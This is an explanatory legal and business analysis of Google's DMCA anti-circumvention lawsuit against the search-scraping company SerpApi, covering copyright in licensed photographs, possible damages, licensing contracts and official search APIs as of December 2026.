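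It is unclear which content the judge had in mind, but it was most likely Reddit's posts. They are the only content that SerpApi argued lacked creativity, saying that snippets of posts "do not necessarily have the requisite degree of original expression". Google also didn't identify any Reddit posts for the judge to assess, although Reddit had identified some in New York. If this explains the ruling, Google could easily fix the defect by reproducing a few posts as they appear in its search results.

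Feist also allows copyright in an original selection or arrangement of facts. If Google owned such a copyright in its results pages, it would need nobody's permission for SearchGuard. But according to SerpApi, the only protected content Google specifically alleged was the two licensed photographs. A claim to the arrangement would also be hard to make, because software arranges each page in response to a query, and US copyright requires a human author.

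### The photographs of Babe Ruth and Willie Mays

Both photographs are very likely creative enough for copyright. Whether any copyright in them still exists depends more on when they were first published than on when they were taken.

Under the Copyright Act of 1909, which was in force in both 1921 and 1951, an owner generally secured federal copyright by publishing a work with a copyright notice. Publishing it without a notice put it in the public domain. The copyright lasted 28 years, and the owner could renew it for a second term. Congress later lengthened the second term, so a renewed copyright from 1951 lasts 95 years in total. It also made renewal automatic, but only for works copyrighted in 1964 or later. Different rules apply to works still unpublished by 1978.

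The table shows how much the history of each photograph matters, assuming that any publication took place in the United States.

| History of the photograph | Babe Ruth, 1921 | Willie Mays, 1951 |
|---|---|---|
| Published that year without a notice | In the public domain since 1921 | In the public domain since 1951 |
| Published that year with a notice, never renewed | Copyright expired in 1949 | Copyright expired at the end of 1979 |
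| Published that year with a notice, then renewed | Copyright expired at the end of 1996 | Protected until the end of 2046 |
| First published between 1978 and 2002, with a notice if before March 1989 | Protected until at least the end of 2047 | Protected until at least the end of 2047 |
| Not published before 2003 | Protected for 70 years after the photographer's death or, if an employee took it for an employer, until the end of 2041 at the latest | Protected for 70 years after the photographer's death or, if an employee took it for an employer, until the end of 2071 at the latest |

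SerpApi is probably right that the Ruth photograph is in the public domain. Ruth was already famous in 1921, and a newspaper or magazine probably printed the picture soon afterwards. Any authorised US publication before 1931 would be enough. But SerpApi gave only the date of the image, and a photograph can stay in a private collection for decades before anyone publishes it. The credit to the Donaldson Collection and Getty Images does not show when this one was first published.

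SerpApi's lawyers were more cautious about the Mays photograph, and said only that Google had not alleged the "affirmative acts" needed to keep the picture under copyright. If it was published in 1951, those acts were printing a copyright notice and renewing the copyright by the end of 1979.

SerpApi's blog post *Google Tried Again. We're Moving to Dismiss Their Claims a Second Time* drops this caution. It says that the photograph is "no longer covered by copyright" and presents this as something the motion explains. To support the stronger claim, SerpApi would need to know that the picture first appeared without a copyright notice, or that it was published before 1964 and nobody renewed the copyright. SerpApi may well be right, since most owners in that period did not renew. But it offered no evidence that it had searched for a renewal, although the Copyright Office's online catalogue includes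 renewals from 1979. A search under the photographer's name might not be conclusive, because a magazine's renewal could cover a picture it first published.

Google could have avoided this dispute by choosing a recent photograph. The label "Licensed by Google" on the Ruth picture is evidence of a contract, but picture agencies also charge for supplying public domain photographs.

It is also unclear whether the judge ruled on the copyright in either photograph. She did not need to, because Google had not connected either one to any of its four sources of permission.

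### What a third complaint would have to contain

SerpApi had asked for dismissal with prejudice, but federal rules tell judges to allow amendments freely when justice requires it, and the facts missing from Google's complaint might well exist in its files. Search Engine Roundtable expects the next complaint to depend on details about licensing, copyright ownership and specific content. Taken together with the statute and the two rulings, that suggests Google would need to allege:

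1. At least one identified work, shown as it appears on a results page, with enough about its author and publication to suggest that copyright still protects it. A work first published after February 1989 would raise no question about notice or renewal.
2. The owner of the copyright or of the relevant exclusive right, and, if someone else licensed the work to Google, how that licensor got the power to act for the owner. For a Reddit user's post, Google would have to describe the terms between Reddit and its users.
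3. What the owner or its representative said or did to permit technical measures against bots, and when. The contract's own words would be the safest evidence.
4. An occasion on which SerpApi got past SearchGuard and collected a page containing the work, while the permission was in force.
5. A count of violations limited to pages with such works, or a method of producing one. Google might survive a motion to dismiss without this, but would presumably need it to collect damages.

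Google should be able to get most of these facts from its own records and its licensors, without discovery from SerpApi. The owner's permission may be the hardest to show, since Google cannot create it after the fact by rewriting its complaint. If none of its licensors had thought about bots before the lawsuit, more detail about the contracts would only make that clearer.

### The November 30 deadline and the state of the case

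The judge gave Google until November 30 to file again and said she would dismiss the case with prejudice if it missed that deadline. She also required a redline, a copy marking every change from the previous version. SerpApi would then have 21 days to respond, or until December 21 if Google filed on the last day. Discovery remains on hold until she has dealt with the new complaint and any motion to dismiss it.

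News searches on December 6, 2026, six days after the deadline, found no report of a third complaint, so it is not known what, if anything, Google added. The lack of coverage is only weak evidence that Google gave up. Search Engine Journal covered the August complaint within days, but reporters may be less interested in a third attempt, and the parties could have agreed on a later deadline with the judge's approval.

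Search Engine Roundtable thought in November that the case might end soon. But even if Google let the deadline pass, it could appeal a final dismissal to the Ninth Circuit, normally within 30 days of the judgment. It could argue again there that it does not need copyright owners' permission, which might be an attractive option if it has no better evidence of permission to offer.

The finding on creativity makes an appeal riskier. Even if the Ninth Circuit agreed with Google about permission, it could uphold the dismissal because Google had not adequately alleged that copyright protects the content. Google would have a better case on appeal if it first filed a complaint that identified works clearly under copyright, so that permission was the only question left. A third complaint might also get a faster answer. The judge decided SerpApi's second motion 11 weeks after it was filed, while a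 federal appeal often takes a year or more.

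## What would change if content licences could support a ban on scraping?

If Google eventually persuades a court that its licences gave it copyright owners' permission to use SearchGuard, bypassing SearchGuard could violate Section 1201 when the page contains a licensed photograph, but still would not when it contains only links. The California court has rejected Google's evidence of permission twice, so most accounts of what would follow are predictions. The statutory damages and Google's current terms of access are easier to check.

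### Disclosure of Google's contracts

If one of Google's complaints survives, discovery would presumably resume and SerpApi could demand documents relevant to Google's claims. PPC Land expects these to include the full licences, the names of the two unnamed licensors, drafts and negotiation records. That forecast is reasonable, because Google must prove permission and the drafts may show whether anyone had bots in mind when writing "unauthorized". The judge has already said that the information about permission is in Google's "possession, custody, or control", the phrase the federal rules use for documents a party must produce. She could refuse excessive demands, but she could hardly refuse a demand for the contracts themselves.

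A protective order would limit who may see these documents. Such orders often let only the other side's outside lawyers and experts see the most sensitive material, so SerpApi's executives might never learn what Google pays for a photograph. Google could also ask to seal parts of its court filings. But the Ninth Circuit requires "compelling reasons" to seal documents that bear closely on the merits, and a judge who rules on permission will probably have to describe the clause that grants it. So Google could keep its prices secret more easily than its anti-bot terms. Prices can still become public, though. PPC Land points to the antitrust case over Google's search monopoly, which revealed an estimated $20 billion payment to Apple in 2022 for default placement in the Safari browser.

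Google can limit its exposure by relying on fewer contracts. One licence might be enough for a claim over a single photograph, but covering billions of results pages would require permission from many owners, and SerpApi could ask for evidence of each permission.

### The damages and the injunction

SerpApi (2026) put the minimum damages at $7.06 trillion, which corresponds to 35.3 billion acts of circumvention at $200 each, or about six months of scraping at 200 million queries a day. That figure counts every results page, including pages with no copyrighted content, for which Google can no longer claim damages.

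If 1% of the pages held licensed works, a figure used only for illustration, the minimum would fall to $70.6 billion. That is still more than the $63.35 billion Google's search business took in in the third quarter of 2026, according to Novaknown.

| Share of acts that reached licensed works (illustrative) | Number of acts | Damages at $200 each | Damages at $2,500 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 35.3 billion | $7.06 trillion | $88.25 trillion |
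| 1% | 353 million | $70.6 billion | $882.5 billion |
| 0.01% | 3.53 million | $706 million | $8.825 billion |
| One in a million | 35,300 | $7.06 million | $88.25 million |

Each percentage point is worth at least $70.6 billion, so both sides would have good reason to dispute the share. They could also dispute the table's assumption that every query counts as a separate act, because Google (2025) alleged that SerpApi shares solved challenges between machines. If a thousand queries rely on the same solved challenge, Google would presumably count a thousand violations, while SerpApi could argue that it circumvented SearchGuard once.

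The exact share hardly affects whether SerpApi would survive, because a company with a few million dollars in annual revenue could not pay the damages in any of the first three rows and might struggle to pay those in the last.

That is also why Google wants an injunction. At 200 million queries a day and the same 1% share, the minimum would rise by $400 million a day. SerpApi could leave a judgment unpaid and keep scraping, but it would risk contempt of court if it ignored an injunction.

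Google would not get an injunction automatically. Under eBay v. MercExchange, a 2006 Supreme Court patent decision that courts have since applied to copyright, a judge must also weigh the hardship to each side and the public interest. The share of pages with licensed content matters a great deal here. If it is 1%, SerpApi can argue that a complete ban would mostly cover pages that the DMCA does not protect. Google can answer that a narrower order would be unworkable, because SerpApi often cannot know whether a page contains a licensed photograph until it has collected the page.

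### Google's own use of other people's content

Meredith Rose warned that stressing the copyrighted material in Knowledge Panels could invite lawsuits against Google. She also told Ars Technica, in *Google Won't Give Up Odd War Against AI Web Scraping*, that it could draw Google into another fight over fair use. The risk grows as Google counts more kinds of content, because each new category raises the question of why Google pays some owners and not others. Google has some legal protection, since the Ninth Circuit held in Perfect 10 v. Amazon, a 2007 case about image search, that Google's unlicensed thumbnail images were probably fair use.

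Rose was talking about Knowledge Panels, but Novaknown extended her point to AI Overviews, the summaries that Google generates from web pages. PPC Land connected the lawsuit to publishers' complaints about these summaries. Penske Media sued Google in September 2025, alleging that the company uses its search monopoly to make publishers supply content for AI features without payment. PPC Land argues that Google says much the same about SerpApi as publishers say about Google, namely that scraping burdens the site, undermines investment in content and deprives rights holders of payment.

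Publishers can quote those statements, but they would have trouble basing a DMCA claim on them. As PPC Land acknowledges, Google's crawler identifies itself and Google says it obeys robots.txt, so publishers don't accuse it of bypassing a barrier. They mainly object that they cannot refuse Google's AI features without disappearing from search, which is an antitrust question.

### Would licensors gain protection?

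PPC Land predicts that licensors would gain bargaining power, because Google's case would depend on the terms they had agreed to. Its example is Reddit, which entered talks with Google in July 2026 to renew their contract. The prediction became less convincing in November, when the court found Google's account of that contract insufficient. Reddit also needs Google's cooperation, because its own lawsuit relies on SearchGuard and the same contract.

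The wording of contracts would probably change first. Google would have good reason to ask for a sentence letting it use technical measures against bots, and a picture agency would lose almost nothing by agreeing. Agencies would then need matching terms from their photographers, and platforms would need them from their users. Such clauses could soon become standard text that few people read. They would still count as permission for Google's measures, but not for those used against scraping that happened before the clauses were agreed.

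Such a clause would give a licensor some protection. Google would pay to run SearchGuard and perhaps to sue scrapers, and fewer copies of the licensor's pictures would reach companies that pay nothing for them. But statutory damages go to whoever brings the lawsuit, so a licensor would receive none of Google's award unless their contract provided for it. The clause also wouldn't protect copies of the same pictures on other websites.

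Licensors can also sue on their own behalf, as Reddit has done. The New York ruling makes this easier because, according to Loeb & Loeb, owners need only have broadly authorised measures to control access. A newspaper that blocks bots from articles by its own staff is in an even stronger position, since it owns the articles and does the blocking itself.

Ordinary websites would gain much less, because Google shows extracts from their pages without a licence. Few could afford a federal lawsuit, and selling access rarely earns them much. PPC Land reports that one publishing company earned $174 in total from AI crawler payments, while Reddit's data licensing brought in $36 million in a single quarter. Google could try to extend its claim to these sites by asking their owners to authorise SearchGuard in the terms of its free webmaster tools. There is no evidence that it has done so, but it would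 have more reason to if a court accepted permission given through standard terms.

### Which results would be risky to buy?

Search Engine Journal concluded after the July ruling that scraping plain results is safer than collecting copyrighted extras such as Knowledge Panel images. Links and facts carry the least risk. SerpApi told the court that Google's AI-generated answers were also no longer part of the case. Licensed photographs would carry the most risk, as would song lyrics if Google licenses them. Reddit extracts fall in between, since the New York court has let claims over them proceed but the California court has not.

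This ranking is of limited use to customers, because SearchGuard controls access to the whole page. A search-ranking tool may keep only the positions of the links, but SerpApi has still collected any photograph beside them. The risk therefore depends more on the search query than on the data the customer keeps. Avoiding searches for celebrities would help a little, but shopping queries often return merchants' pictures, and many marketers want to track those queries.

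Google has sued SerpApi, not its customers. A customer that only receives the results is harder to accuse of circumvention, but a court refused to dismiss Reddit's claims against Perplexity because Perplexity allegedly set the terms of the searches and ran the queries. SerpApi's "U.S. Legal Shield" would offer limited protection in such a case, because its $2 million limit would cover statutory damages for only 10,000 violations at the minimum rate, or 800 at the maximum.

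Most customers have more reason to worry about losing their supply of search results. SerpApi told Ars Technica that its business had kept growing during the lawsuits but that its customers faced uncertainty. An AI company could replace some of what it buys by using another search index, but a ranking tool cannot, because its customers want to know where they appear on Google.

### Official access to Google's results

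Google sells some automated access to search results, but the main service that developers could sign up for, the Custom Search JSON API, is about to close. Its users have until January 1, 2027 to move to another service, according to Google's *Evolving Programmable Search Engine*. The table shows the main options in December 2026.

| Service | Who can use it | What it provides | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
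| Custom Search JSON API | Existing customers | Web search results as data | 10,000 queries a day; closes January 1, 2027 |
| Vertex AI Search | Business customers of Google's cloud service | Search across chosen websites | As a replacement for Custom Search, up to 50 domains |
| Web Search Service API | Companies with a partner agreement | Full web search, up to 20 results per request | No public price, query limit or way to become a partner |
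| Search Researcher Result API | Approved researchers | The code of the results page as a browser would receive it | Non-commercial use only; a quota for each 24 hours |

Only the partner service looks like a long-term commercial replacement for SerpApi. Search Engine Journal's *Google Documents Partner-Only API For Full-Web Search Results* reported in September that each request must include the searching user's IP address. That suits a website that shows results to its visitors, but not a ranking tool that checks thousands of queries with no user present. Developers who need the full web can fill in a form and wait for a custom quote, according to heise online's *Google is discontinuing its free web search index for developers*.

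The same article puts the price of Google's earlier paid services at about $5 per 1,000 requests. Novaknown says SerpApi's customers pay more than this because they need volume that Google will not sell them. Novaknown is right about the volume, since SerpApi's largest plan allows about 1.8 million searches a day. But customers on that plan pay about $2 per 1,000, which is less than Google charged.

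AI developers have another option through Google's cloud service. Shi (2026) announced in *Expanding Choice in Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* that developers could connect Google's Gemini models to search results from Parallel Web Systems and store the data they retrieve. Parallel has its own index, so developers get web pages to summarise but not Google's ranking.

Courts and regulators may give AI search companies other ways to get Google's data. The final judgment in the US search monopoly case requires Google to supply results and data to qualified competitors, though Google has appealed. In July 2026 the European Commission ordered Google to share anonymised search data with rivals, including AI chatbots. PPC Land points out that the US remedy is meant for rival search and answer engines, not for resellers. The US judgment might therefore let an AI search company get from Google some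 of what it now buys from SerpApi, while SerpApi itself would get nothing.

### Open access and the choices of rights holders

Search Engine Journal's *SerpApi Challenges Google's Right To Sue Over SERP Scraping* predicted in February that Google's theory would let any platform that displays licensed content block automated access to public pages. The July ruling narrowed that possibility by requiring the content owners' permission. If a standard licence clause were enough to give that permission, many of these platforms could still block automated access.

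Rose thinks SerpApi is right on policy, even if it hasn't "endeared itself to a lot of people". She told Ars Technica that publishers have reacted to AI scraping since 2023 with a "re-enclosure" of the web, which also harms research, archiving, journalism and public health reporting. Some of this work depends on collecting pages anonymously and in bulk. Google's programme for researchers only partly solves this, because Google decides who may use it, even when applicants want to study Google, and its ban on commercial use may exclude newspapers. An opinion piece in Search Engine Journal argued more broadly that machines should be allowed to read anything on the open web, including Google's pages.

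Google argues that scraping takes the decision away from content owners. DeLaine Prado wrote that scrapers like SerpApi "give sites no choice at all". Google says in its complaint that SerpApi pays rights holders no licence fees, shares no revenue with them and sends no visitors to their websites. This argument is strong for a photographer who lives on licence fees. It is weaker for ordinary websites, because the lawsuit can no longer protect results without copyrighted content.

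Licensed photographs and links appear on the same page, so a ban on scraping that protects photographers also blocks access to facts that nobody owns. Google could separate them by selling a version of its partner service to any paying customer. That service returns mainly titles, web addresses and snippets, so it would meet much of the demand without handing over licensed pictures. Google may have good commercial reasons not to sell such a version, but it doesn't need to withhold one to protect photographers.

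### Blocking scrapers without a court

Google can keep blocking bots whatever the court decides, because neither dismissal restricts what it does on its own website. Its technical measures also protect plain links, which its copyright claim doesn't cover.

*Google.com/goto Explained* (Kazlauskas, 2026) reports that many results now link to an intermediate Google address, which conceals the destination until someone follows the link. People who click notice no difference, but a ranking tool must follow each link to learn which site it leads to, and one check can take 500 to 1,000 requests. That estimate comes from an interested party, since Kazlauskas writes for Decodo, which sells scraping services. Google confirmed the change in August 2026 and said only that it regularly deploys "technical measures against evolving forms of abuse".

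Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Bringing Back 100 Search Results Parameter* reported in October that outside tracking tools were "not working so well these days". It also mentioned that one user had reported seeing 99 results on a single page, which the author could not reproduce. It raised the possibility that Google's other defences were now good enough for it to bring back longer pages.

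Blocking requires Google to keep paying engineers to respond to each new workaround, and it cannot recover data that SerpApi has already sold. But Google can block scrapers without any licensor's permission and without showing anyone its contracts.
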